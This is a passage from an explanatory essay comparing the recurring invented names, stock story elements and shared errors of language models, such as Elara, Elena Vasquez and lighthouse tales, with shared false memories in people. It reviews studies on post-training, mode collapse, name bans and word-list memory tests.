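Searching the training data would help, but wouldn't settle the question. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that finds exact matches between a model's output and its full training data within seconds. It needs access to that data, which none of the companies behind Churilov's five models has published. Even a match wouldn't prove that the models copied the name. A programmer who overextends the same naming rule may have posted the same wrong name on a forum, and the models might have invented it anyway. Recent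 training data also contains text written by earlier models, so a shared name could have started as one model's invention.

Shared errors on other tasks are no easier to explain. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar post-training and similar architecture as possible causes. But much of the correlation may come from how it defines an error, as the forecast minus the outcome, because the outcome is the same for every model. If half the events happen, two forecasters who give unrelated random answers, typically 20 points above or below 50%, will have errors that correlate at about 0.86.

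A more decisive experiment would be to train two small models on collections of code that share naming conventions but no documents. If the models still invented the same packages, shared documents couldn't be the cause. Researchers could also remove every document containing a particular wrong name from a model's training data, retrain the model and see whether it still produces the name.

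## Recurring invented people and the effect of post-training

A programming question often contains part of the package name that a model then invents, but a request for "a fictional researcher" contains no part of a name. A name that recurs across such requests therefore reflects the model's own habits. These names make it easier to see what post-training adds to those habits, although they aren't false claims.

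### Default names in Claude, Gemini and GPT

Brzozowski and Chung wrote 30 prompts that asked for one fictional expert, such as a neuroscientist for a short story, and another 30 that asked for two. They ran the first set at temperature 1 on nine versions of Claude, about ten versions of GPT, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also ran the second set on all the Claude versions, Gemini, and some of the GPT versions.

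Gemini named Aris Thorne in 28 of its 30 responses to the first set (93%). No GPT model named Elara Voss in more than 23% of its responses. Claude usually named its expert Elena Vasquez, and when the prompt asked for two people, the other was often Marcus Chen.

| Claude version, by release date | Vasquez, when asked for one expert | Vasquez, when asked for two | Chen, when asked for two | Both together |
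|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 66% | 60% | 30% | 23% |
| Opus 4 | 30% | 37% | 27% | 20% |
| Opus 4.1 | 16% | 23% | 20% | 13% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 27% | 23% | 10% |
| Opus 4.5 | 30% | 13% | 10% | 3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 23% | 13% | 3% | 3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 10% | 7% | 3% | 3% |

With 30 prompts, each response is worth about three percentage points, so small differences between versions mean little. The fall from 66% to 6% in the Sonnet models is far too large to be due to chance. The Opus models went from 30% to 16%, back up to 30%, and then down to 10%, which is not clearly a decline.

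Brzozowski and Chung conclude that Anthropic actively suppressed the names, but ordinary retraining could also replace one default with another. Elena Rodriguez, an earlier favourite, still appeared in 16% of Opus 4's responses but had vanished by Sonnet 4.5, while Vasquez remained. Brzozowski and Chung also mention that the first name Priya replaces Elena in later versions.

The two names appear together more often than expected by chance, but the association is weaker than the paper suggests. They appeared together in 26 of the 270 responses for pairs, compared with about 13 expected if the names occurred independently within each version. In Sonnet 4, the version with the highest rate, both names were so common that they would have appeared together in 18% of responses by chance.

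The name a model defaults to also depends on the character's role. Marcus Chen almost never appeared when the prompt asked for a single scientist. But in a test by Jochen Voss that Brzozowski and Chung cite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave that name to a software developer in all 100 runs. A rate of 0% or 100% for one kind of request is therefore weak evidence of how often a model uses the name overall.

Each of the three model families reuses a stock invented expert, but the expert differs between families. Two Gemini users would very probably get the same invented scientist, while a Gemini user and a Claude user almost certainly would not.

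### The same lighthouse in four models

Stories show more overlap. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) ran five variants of the request "Write a story" 1,000 times each on four models. Three were small commercial models, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the fourth was the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the occupations keeper, baker, mayor, clockmaker, fisherman, librarian and conductor, and "lighthouse".

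Hamilton and Mimno picked the 11 words because they were so common in these stories, so the total was bound to be high. The figures for single words are more informative. A lighthouse appears in 51.2% of these stories, but in only 0.09% of 272,600 stories that people wrote for a Reddit forum. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

"Elias" occurs 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories, about 900 times its rate of 2.7 per million in a collection of 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021. Neither human collection is a perfect comparison, because novelists choose their own subjects and the Reddit writers were responding to varied prompts. Nobody has asked thousands of people to just "write a story". They might well fall back on a few stock ideas too, but surely they wouldn't choose the same title more than half the time.

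The four models differ much more in their names than in their settings. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-mini | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

Gemini's hero is usually Elias, GPT's is Mara and OLMo's is Elara, while Claude rarely uses any of the three. Here too, model families share the habit of reusing names more than they share the names themselves, although all four write about lighthouses.

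Some first names do recur across models from different companies. In the ordinary stories that Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected, Elara was among the three most common names for 12 of 20 models, including models from Google, Alibaba, Nvidia and DeepSeek. Several of the 20 are variants of one another, but models from four developers can't all have settled on such a rare name by chance.

### Tracing the words in OLMo 3

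OLMo 3's training data is public, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source of the lighthouses in its output. The pretraining text is an unlikely source, because in the fiction it contains, "Elara" appears about once per million words and "lighthouse" fewer than five times.

They then used a classifier to pick out 78,958 stories from the post-training data. Only 3,053 of these, or just under 4%, contain any of the 11 words. The share rises over the stages of post-training. It is 3.0% in supervised tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers, 8.0% in the preference data, which marks one of two answers as better, and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning. (The counts by stage add up to 3,010, slightly below the stated total.)

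The tracing rules out the simplest explanation, that models write about lighthouses because their training text is full of them. It also shows that the favoured names are far more common in post-training data than in ordinary fiction. "Elara" appears about 90 times as often in the post-training stories as in the pretraining fiction, and 60 times as often again in OLMo's own stories. The frequency of "lighthouse" only doubles between the pretraining fiction and the post-training stories, then rises nearly 200-fold in OLMo's own. The training data therefore partly explains why OLMo uses "Elara" so often, but hardly explains its use of "lighthouse".

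Something must amplify the small minority of post-training stories that are harmless tales about clockmakers. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content common in the other stories, leaving these, but they haven't tested this.

A more mundane possibility is that most of the training stories answer detailed requests. About three-quarters come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and many are fan fiction about characters from games and cartoons. A model asked only to "write a story" is given no character, so it may draw mainly on the few training examples where the user didn't give one either. Lighthouses could be very common in those examples and still rare overall. Hamilton and Mimno found the lighthouse stories concentrated among generic fiction, which fits this explanation, but they didn't count the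 replies to bare requests separately.

The 8.0% figure for the preference data is also hard to interpret, because it covers only the answers marked as better. If the rejected answers mention lighthouses just as often, the comparisons would not train the model to favour lighthouses. The rejected answers are in the same public dataset, so this would be easy to check. Sampling stories after each stage of training, or removing the 3,053 stories and training the model again, would provide stronger evidence.

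### How preference tuning concentrates probability

Preference tuning can turn a slight advantage into near-certainty. The developer first collects judgments about which of two answers is better and uses them to assign every possible answer y a reward, r(y). Training then raises the model's average reward while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point. In the standard version, it maximizes

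average reward − β × KL(p_new ‖ p_old)

Here p_old and p_new are the model's probabilities before and after tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far they have moved apart, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution by setting the derivative for each answer to zero, with a multiplier λ that keeps the probabilities summing to one:

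r(y) − β [ln(p_new(y) / p_old(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

Solving for the new probability gives

p_new(y) = p_old(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a model names its hero Elara in 1% of stories, and those stories earn a reward two points higher than the rest. With β = 0.5, tuning multiplies Elara's weight by e⁴, or about 55, and her share rises to 36%. With β = 0.25, the multiplier is e⁸, or nearly 3,000, and her share rises to 97%.

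A rare name can therefore become dominant if stories that use it consistently earn more reward. Nobody has shown that stories about Elara do, though. Even if they do, the reward might favour something else about those stories, such as their tone, and the name would spread along with it.

### Familiar text as a tiebreaker

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who judge answers systematically prefer familiar text. It calls this typicality bias and connects it with findings in psychology that people like things more when they have seen them before or can process them easily.

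To test it, they took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings from a public dataset. They measured how probable each answer was under a pretrained model, as a proxy for how typical it was. The more probable answer tended to receive the higher helpfulness score. The weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another, where 0 would mean no bias. The test controls only for correctness, so part of the effect may be due to better writing, which can make an answer both more predictable and more helpful.

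If the reward includes a bonus of α × ln p_old(y), the formula for the tuned model becomes

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y)^γ × e^(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

where r_true is the part of the reward that reflects real quality. When several answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them and only the power γ matters. Because γ is greater than 1, tuning then has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ, except that it acts on whole answers and is built into the weights.

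This sharpening makes each model repeat itself more, but it can make two models agree less. Suppose that models A and B choose among three equally good names, start with slightly different favourites, and go through tuning with γ = 3:

| Name | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Mara | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Elara | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

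With tuning, the chance that model A gives the same name twice rises from 38% to 64%, while the chance that A and B give the same name falls from 34% to 27%. With γ = 7, these chances become 94% and 5%. If the same name had been the most likely one in both models before tuning, sharpening would have made them give the same name more often.

That would explain why each model family has its own stock expert. Pretraining text doesn't strongly favor any one name for a fictional scientist, so small differences between models determine which name is most likely, and tuning magnifies those differences.

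Typicality bias explains the name Elara less well, because it strengthens outputs that are already likely and the name is very rare in pretraining text. The name may still be likely in particular contexts, such as the first line of a fantasy story. Or supervised tuning may have made it common before preference tuning began.

Other explanations of mode collapse don't depend on biased raters. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximizing average reward. Without a penalty, the best strategy is always to give the highest-scoring answer, however slight its lead, and the KL term only counteracts this incentive. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a model learns to repeat one acceptable answer much more easily than it learns to spread its probability correctly over all of them. When β is small,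 training tends to produce a model that repeats one answer.

Supervised tuning is a less consistent cause. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that it can leave a model's answers less or more varied than the target, depending on the model and the dataset.

Whatever the cause, the effect can be too strong for a user to undo by raising the temperature. According to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), instruction-tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls when the prompt asked for a choice with equal odds. In some cases the top option led by more than 14 logits, which makes it over a million times as likely as the alternative at temperature 1 and still about 1,100 times as likely at temperature 2.

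### Names inherited from another model

Developers often train one model on text that another has written, and the second model can pick up the first one's stock characters. Brzozowski and Chung first noticed the names this way. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) describes a method they had developed with two colleagues, which compares a fine-tuned model's token probabilities with those of the original model and exaggerates the differences to show what the model learned in fine-tuning.

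In tests of models tuned on synthetic documents, a Dr. Elena Rodriguez kept appearing across five unrelated subjects. Claude Sonnet had written the documents and used her, its default invented expert at the time, in all of them, though nobody had meant to teach the models about her.

The same thing may have happened with OLMo 3. Some of the post-training datasets in which Hamilton and Mimno found lighthouse words have "r1" or "qwq" in their names, which suggests that DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ wrote the answers. If several developers train on such datasets, one model's habit could spread to many others. That would explain why models from several companies favour a name that is almost absent from published novels. This is a guess, because the developers of the commercial models don't publish their post-training data.

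Inheritance should make models more alike, while sharpening can make them differ, and both could be happening. Inherited text could give many models the same few candidates, and preference tuning could then lead different models to favor different ones.

### Convergence in open-ended answers

*Artificial Hivemind* extends the question from names to whole answers. Liwei Jiang and colleagues took 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as writing a motto for a social media page, and collected 50 answers to each from 25 models. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. Unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, and identical ones score 1.

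Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. For pairs of different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, whose answers had an average similarity of 0.81, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases. Two Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto, but they come from the same company. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or contamination with synthetic text as possible causes and leave the question open.

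The scale makes these numbers look more impressive than they are. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two answers to the same prompt typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". Two models with an average similarity of 0.71 may therefore share little except the question. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8. In one of the original experiments, 61% of pairs did, so the excess is real, but it is two or three times the baseline, not hundreds of times.

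Counting ideas gives a clearer result than measuring similarity. The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time, which supposedly produced two groups of answers, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. In the original responses from 43 open models, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used anything related to weaving. In new responses from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% used a river.

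Among the new answers that offered a single metaphor, 85% used a river. Two such answers picked at random would therefore both use a river about 72% of the time, and they would often come from different companies' models. Different models never agreed on an invented expert nearly that often.

The likely reason is that the river was already the obvious choice. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so every model probably starts with the river as its most likely answer, and sharpening then makes it even more likely. People might converge just as much if asked the same question. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

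The less common ideas are still available after post-training. Asking for "startling, unexpected imagery", or telling the model to avoid what most language models would write, reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% across 12 topics. These percentages include only answers with an identifiable idea, and the changed prompts also produced more answers that were impossible to classify. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

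### What happens when a user bans the names

Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested several ways to stop models from reusing the same character names. They generated 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German with 20 models, mostly using eight methods. In the main tests, every story had to include five given objects or scenes in order. When the models named characters freely, the chance that two characters shared a name (the collision probability) averaged 7.3%.

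A general instruction to avoid clichéd names didn't help. Collisions rose slightly, though not by more than chance could explain. Forbidding each model from using its own 20 most common names worked better, but other names took their place. Gemma 3 switched from Tiber (68 characters) to Hemlock (44), and Ministral 3 switched from Elias (30) to Veyra (42).

Sharpening predicts this kind of displacement. If three names have probabilities of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05 and a ban removes the first, the other two rescale to 0.77 and 0.23, which is about as concentrated as before. Real models can produce many more names, so the ban did reduce total collisions, from 7.3% to 1.6%. Collisions between previously common names fell from 7.0% to 0.2%, while collisions between new names rose from about 0.2% to 1.4%. The overall drop is a large improvement, although the paper says that lists "do not remove slop".

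The ban made the names less plausible. In English stories, the share of characters whose first name appears in US birth records fell from 52% to 20%. The ban also backfired on Llama 3.3 70B, which otherwise rarely names its characters. When given a list of forbidden names, the model often named its characters and called 78 of them Zorvath.

The most effective method took the choice of names out of the story:

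1. The model writes the story with placeholders for the characters.
2. It proposes five sets of names and states a probability for each set.
3. A program scores each name by its share of characters in the model's ordinary stories or in the current batch, whichever is larger.
4. The program picks the most probable set in which every name scores below 2%, or the lowest-scoring set if none qualifies.
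5. It inserts the names and updates its count, so that any new favourite soon becomes unavailable.

This reduced collisions by about 95%, to 0.4%, but used 3.3 times the usual number of tokens. English names remained fairly realistic, with 44% appearing in the birth records. Three readers who compared stories without knowing the method showed no significant preference against it.

Most of the improvement came from asking for several candidates. Placeholders and drafting alone, without scoring or rejection, brought collisions down to 0.8%. Zhang and colleagues, who devised this way of prompting, argue that it works because a model asked for one joke gives its most typical joke, while a model asked for five jokes with probabilities gives a typical list, which contains different jokes. In their creative writing tests, the method recovered about two-thirds of the variety that the model had before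 post-training. Post-training therefore seems to change which answer comes first without erasing the others.

However, drafting keeps no record of earlier stories. With drafting alone, one Qwen model still named 9% to 12% of its characters Elara throughout a run of 209 stories, and only the running count eliminated the name.

### From fiction to false claims

The narrowing also affects correct answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to name a US state, they mostly gave California or Texas. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) reports that models asked 100 times for a text about a famous physicist covered only about 6% of the physicists on a Wikipedia list and chose Einstein most often. Asked ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, they always gave Euclid's proof, although mathematicians have published around 200.

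These questions resemble fiction in that many answers are equally acceptable. But when a question has a single right answer, the reward should favour that answer over the familiar one. The closest evidence comes from *The Alignment Tax*, a 2026 paper by Mingyi Liu that Mozo Quesada and colleagues summarize. After preference tuning, all of a model's sampled answers had the same meaning on 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Semantic entropy would miss any errors among those answers.

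Whether an invented reference behaves like a fictional name depends largely on whether the rater checks it. A rater who looks up an invented title will give it a low reward, and may give "I don't know" a higher one. If she doesn't check, two invented titles look equally good to her, and the more familiar-sounding one has the advantage. Preference tuning would then sharpen the model's guesses just as it sharpens its choice of names. This follows from the formula, but none of these studies tested it on false claims.

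The effect of tuning also depends on the starting probabilities. Raising equal probabilities to a power leaves them equal, so tuning can't create a favourite where the model had none. This may be why DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. Sharpening is more likely to affect package names, because the question and the naming conventions already favour a few options.

Post-training is probably not the main cause of agreement between models. In the *Shared Imagination* experiment, two models without post-training matched the marked answers to made-up questions almost as often as the chat models did. The comparison is rough because the chat models were different models, but the small gap leaves little for post-training to explain. Post-training probably has a larger effect on how often a single model repeats itself.

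Researchers could measure both effects by giving the same package prompts to an open model before and after each stage of post-training, at the same temperature. If sharpening is the main mechanism, repetition within the model should rise after preference tuning, and overlap with other models should rise only for names that were already the most likely in both.

It also isn't known whether Claude would offer Elena Vasquez to a user who asked for a real expert. None of Brzozowski and Chung's prompts asked for one. Papers in journals that don't exist now list her as an author, but whoever produced those papers may have asked for invented authors.

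## Shared false memories in people and tests for them in models

People who have never met can misremember the same thing in the same way. Many picture the Monopoly man with a monocle, although he doesn't normally wear one. Psychologists have studied errors like this for almost a century. In most of their experiments, they chose what people saw or heard, so they could tell which details people had added. It is much harder to tell which details a language model has added, because its training text is enormous and often secret.

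### Retold stories and remembered rooms

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett described an early example in *Remembering* (1932). He had 20 people read "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale, twice. They wrote it down from memory about 15 minutes later, then again after delays of hours to years. In the story, two young men are hunting seals when warriors in canoes invite them to join a raid. One goes, and during the battle he hears that he has been wounded. He feels nothing and decides that his companions are ghosts. He goes home and tells everyone, but at sunrise something black comes out of his mouth and he dies.

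The retellings became shorter and more like an English story. Canoes turned into boats, and hunting seals became fishing. Some people dropped the ghosts or explained them away, and the black thing became foam at the mouth or the man's departing soul. Bartlett argued that his readers had similar ideas of how a story should go and changed whatever didn't fit.

Bartlett gave examples rather than counts, and his delays varied from person to person, so his book doesn't show how often two readers made the same change. Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's Repeated Reproduction Experiments Be Replicated?*, repeated the experiment with fixed delays of up to six months and also found that people distorted more of what they remembered as time passed.

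Brewer and Treyens (1981), in *Role of Schemata in Memory for Places*, counted how many people falsely recalled the same object. Each participant waited 35 seconds in what looked like a graduate student's office, then went to another room for a surprise memory test. Of the 30 who wrote down what they had seen, 29 listed the desk, but only eight listed a skull. Nine listed books, although there were none in the office.

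If we picked two of these 30 people at random, both would have listed books only about 8% of the time (9/30 × 8/29). An error can therefore be common in a group even though most pairs of people don't share it.

The experimenters left the books out on purpose. Steyvers and Hemmer (2012) point out that false-memory experiments typically withhold the item people most expect, which can make prior knowledge look mostly harmful. In an ordinary office, someone who assumed there were books would usually be right. A list that contains only invented packages is biased in the same way.

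Findings conflict on how expectations affect memory for objects that really were in the room. Brewer and Treyens found that people remembered expected objects better, but other experiments found better memory for unusual ones. Quent and colleagues (2022) suggest that both can be true if people remember very expected and very unexpected objects better than those in between. The pattern for false memories is simpler. Lew and Howe (2017) note that people are less likely to falsely recollect things that don't fit the scene, perhaps because they assume they would have remembered something so odd.

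### The "sleep" list

Word lists can produce shared errors much more often. James Deese (1959), in *On the Prediction of Occurrence of Particular Verbal Intrusions in Immediate Recall*, read 36 lists of 12 words to 50 students, who wrote down what they remembered after each one. Every list consisted of common associates of a word that was not on it, which psychologists now call the critical lure. After the list for "sleep", 44% of the students wrote down "sleep", but nobody wrote down "butterfly" after the list for that word.

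The direction of the association seems to explain the difference. "Butterfly" makes people think of "yellow" and "net", but those words rarely make people think of butterflies, whereas "bed" and "tired" readily suggest sleep. Across Deese's lists, the average strength of the association from the list words to the lure correlated with false recall at 0.87.

Roediger and McDermott revived the method in *Creating False Memories* (1995). Their list for the lure "sleep" was *bed, rest, awake, tired, dream, wake, snooze, blanket, doze, slumber, snore, nap, peace, yawn, drowsy*. In their second experiment, 30 students heard 16 lists of 15 words. They tried to recall eight lists immediately and did arithmetic after the other eight. In the recall tests, they wrote down the lure 55% of the time. They made even more errors on a later recognition test, where they said which words they had heard.

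| Share of words that students said they had heard | Lists they had recalled | Lists followed by arithmetic | Lists they had not heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words on the list | 79% | 65% | 11% |
| Critical lures | 81% | 72% | 16% |

The students accepted the lures about as often as the words they had heard. They could also say whether they remembered hearing a word or just knew that it had been there. For the lists they had recalled, they claimed to remember hearing 58% of the lures, almost exactly the same percentage as for the words that had been on the lists.

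Some lists produce false memories far more often than others. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott, in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, tested 36 lists and found that at least 60% of people falsely recalled "sleep" and "window", but only 10% falsely recalled "king". At those rates, two people who study the same list will both add "sleep" at least 36% of the time, but both will add "king" only 1% of the time. If each person instead added a random word from the thousand most common, their words would match once in a thousand tries. As with invented package names, the rates differ too much between items for an average to describe them well.

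### Logos and characters

In these experiments, people try to remember something they heard or saw once, often only minutes earlier. A model that invents a package name draws on exposure that was much less recent and more often repeated, so people's errors about things they have seen for years are a better comparison.

Prasad and Bainbridge (2022) studied such errors in *The Visual Mandela Effect as Evidence for Shared and Specific False Memories Across People*. They showed 100 adults three versions of each of 40 well-known logos and characters and asked them to pick the real one. For seven images, people tended to choose the same wrong version, even though they knew the image well and felt confident. These were C-3PO, Curious George, Mr. Monopoly, Pikachu, Waldo and the logos of Volkswagen and Fruit of the Loom. The wrong Pikachu had a black tip on its tail, and the wrong Fruit of the Loom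 logo had a cornucopia, a horn-shaped basket, behind the fruit.

When there are only two wrong versions to choose from, two people who both guess wrong at random will agree half the time, so the choice alone would be weak evidence of a shared false memory. But another 50 people drew images from memory, without being shown any options, and made the same kind of errors.

Exposure to wrong versions doesn't seem to explain most of this. Prasad and Bainbridge searched for the images that people are likely to come across and found that most were correct. They also found no difference between how people inspected the seven images and how they inspected others. If people can converge on an error they have rarely seen, models might too, so a wrong name that many models share need not have been common in their training text.

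### Why people make the same errors

Bartlett explained these errors using schemas, which are people's general knowledge of what a kind of scene, event or story usually contains. According to *The Nature and Functions of Schemas*, he regarded them as real, unconscious mental processes, not just a convenient way to organize data. On this view, a person stores part of what happened and fills in the rest with what is typical. The errors should therefore be typical details, and people with similar backgrounds should make the same ones. For example, someone unfamiliar with academics' offices would have no reason to falsely remember books in one.

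Schemas explain the false memories of the office well, but not why the list for "sleep" produces false memories so much more often than the list for "king", since most people presumably know what to expect of a king too.

Another explanation combines spreading association with a failure of source monitoring, the process by which people work out where a memory came from. Hearing "bed", "tired", "snore" or even the opposite, "awake", brings "sleep" to mind. Later, the person can't tell whether she heard the word or only thought of it. Suppose each of the 15 words has a 10% chance of bringing "sleep" to mind. At least one will then do so 79% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁵). If she correctly rejects the word in a quarter of those cases, she will falsely recall it about 60% of the time. With a 1% chance per word, that figure would be only about 10%.

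This theory predicts that people with similar associations, which in practice mostly means speakers of the same language, will falsely remember the same word. Deese's correlation supports this, as does a larger analysis by Roediger, Watson, McDermott and Gallo, *Factors That Determine False Recall* (2001), which found a correlation of 0.73 over 55 lists. In *Remembering Words Not Presented in Lists* (1997), Gallo, Roberts and Seamon warned people about the lures in advance. The warning reduced false recognition but didn't eliminate it, as one would expect if people can check the source of a memory but not very reliably.

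*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) summarizes a third theory, in which verbatim memory traces preserve the surface details of an experience and gist traces preserve its meaning. Someone who remembers only that the list was about sleeping will accept "sleep", but might also accept "pillow" or "bedtime". People should therefore agree on the theme more reliably than on the exact word. Verbatim traces also fade faster, so false memories should make up a larger share of what people remember over time.

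Young children falsely recall fewer lures than adults do. Gist theory predicts this, because children are slower to notice what the words have in common. But children may also have weaker associations between the words, so the finding doesn't rule out the association-based theory. More than one process could easily contribute to the same error.

None of these explanations accounts for all seven of Prasad and Bainbridge's images. The monocle people misremember on the Monopoly Man fits the schema of a rich old gentleman in a top hat. Pikachu's ears have black tips, so a black tip on the tail extends a real pattern, much as `@ember/service` extends a real naming convention. The cornucopia people misremember in the Fruit of the Loom logo is harder to explain, since people rarely see one.

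The explanations also suggest different kinds of agreement between models. Three models invented titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation that share a theme but not their wording, as the gist explanation would predict. The invented package names match letter for letter, which looks more like the result of a strong association or a shared rule.

### Confabulation in neurology

In neurology, confabulation is usually a symptom of brain damage, often to the frontal lobes or to the memory circuits that Korsakoff's syndrome affects. *Two Types of Confabulation* (Kopelman, 1987) distinguishes spontaneous confabulations, which patients offer without prompting, from provoked ones, which occur when a question tests their memory. A retired patient who insists on leaving the hospital for a business meeting is confabulating spontaneously.

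These stories often draw on the patient's own past, so two patients are unlikely to tell the same one. The shared errors in the experiments came from healthy people. Provoked confabulation is closer to what a language model does, since the model also answers questions without a memory to support the answer. Kopelman found similar errors in healthy people who tried to recall a story after a long delay, and suggested that provoked confabulation may be a normal response to a weak memory. The medical term therefore fits a model's invented answers only loosely, and ordinary false memory is the better comparison for inventions that several models share.

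### Word lists in the prompt

*A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of six open language models on the same word lists that psychologists use. The first message contained 12 lists, and each of 168 further messages asked whether a particular word had been on any of them. The researchers used 30 variations of the prompt and didn't let the models reason step by step. People who study the same lists accept about 70% of the lures.

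| Model | Lures wrongly accepted | Other absent words wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% |

The three larger models made almost no errors. Qwen2 7B made the most, but it accepted other absent words as often as the lures, so its errors came from a general bias toward answering yes. Only Gemma 2 9B and, to a lesser extent, Llama 3.1 8B accepted the lures more often than other absent words.

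Cao and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-4.1, with 120 words from eight lists. The model recognized every word that had been on a list. It also accepted 11.4% of the critical lures, compared with 5.3% of other words that had not been on a list. Cao and colleagues describe this as highly consistent with human false memory, but the students in Roediger and McDermott's experiment accepted 72% to 81% of the lures. If each test included one lure per list, GPT-4.1 accepted an average of about one of the eight lures per test.

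Even the gap between 11.4% and 5.3% may have little to do with the lists. Roediger and McDermott's students accepted lures slightly more often than other words (16% compared with 11%) even when they hadn't heard the corresponding lists, perhaps because lures are more familiar words. Testing GPT-4.1 on the lures for lists it hadn't seen would show whether it also accepts them more often.

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B rejected every lure in the same study, but Cao and colleagues ran each model only once. A model that accepts 7% of lures would reject all eight more than half the time, so this result is compatible with the small effect that de Langis and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B.

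Using famous lists is also a problem because a model may have learned the right answer from a textbook. Psychologists have published these lists many times, along with the fact that "sleep" isn't on the "sleep" list.

Another experiment by Cao and colleagues avoids this problem because it uses made-up names. They gave GPT-4.1 a long list of object-location pairs, then asked whether various test pairs had been on it. Half of the test pairs were new combinations of objects and locations from the list. When each object and location appeared in one pair, the model wrongly accepted 16.9% of the new combinations. When each appeared in 20 pairs, it wrongly accepted 52.5%. It recognized at least 97% of the real pairs in both cases.

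The researchers also compared the probabilities that the model gave to "old" and "new", using the score

a = log [P(old) / P(new)]

For new combinations, the average score rose from about −4.7, where the model gives "old" a probability of about 1%, to 0, where it gives 50%. These combinations became more familiar as their parts appeared more often, while the real pairs became no harder to recognize.

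People make this kind of error too. In an experiment by Reder and Ross (1983), cited by Cao and colleagues, false alarms rose from 9% to 22% as the number of facts about each item went from one to four. For invented names, this kind of experiment seems more relevant than the word lists, because a name like `pyzorb` also combines familiar parts. A model can make this error even when the facts are in its prompt. In the full test, which put 980 pairs and 1,960 questions in one conversation, the share of new combinations that the model wrongly accepted rose from 12.7% at the start to 64.9% at the end.

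### Similarity between embeddings

A much closer match with human error rates comes from a system that doesn't read the list at all. Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, took the 24 lists that Roediger and McDermott used and converted each word into an embedding. They measured how similar the words were by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

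Here u and v are the embeddings of two words. The system counts a word as familiar if its similarity to the studied words exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 0.82, it accepted the lures 58.3% of the time, which Ray Barman and colleagues compare with a human rate of about 55%.

They say they tuned nothing to obtain the match. They chose 0.82 because the system accepted no unrelated words at that threshold, and they call this a convention with no special theoretical status. But any higher threshold would also exclude all the unrelated words, along with more of the lures. The criterion therefore allows a range of false-alarm rates, and the result near 55% is only one of them. The 58.3% rate comes from accepting 14 lures across 24 lists, so its margin of error is about 20 percentage points.

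The comparison also uses the wrong human figure, 55%, which is how often Roediger and McDermott's students wrote down the lure in a recall test. The embedding system performs a recognition test, for which the human figures were 72% and 81%.

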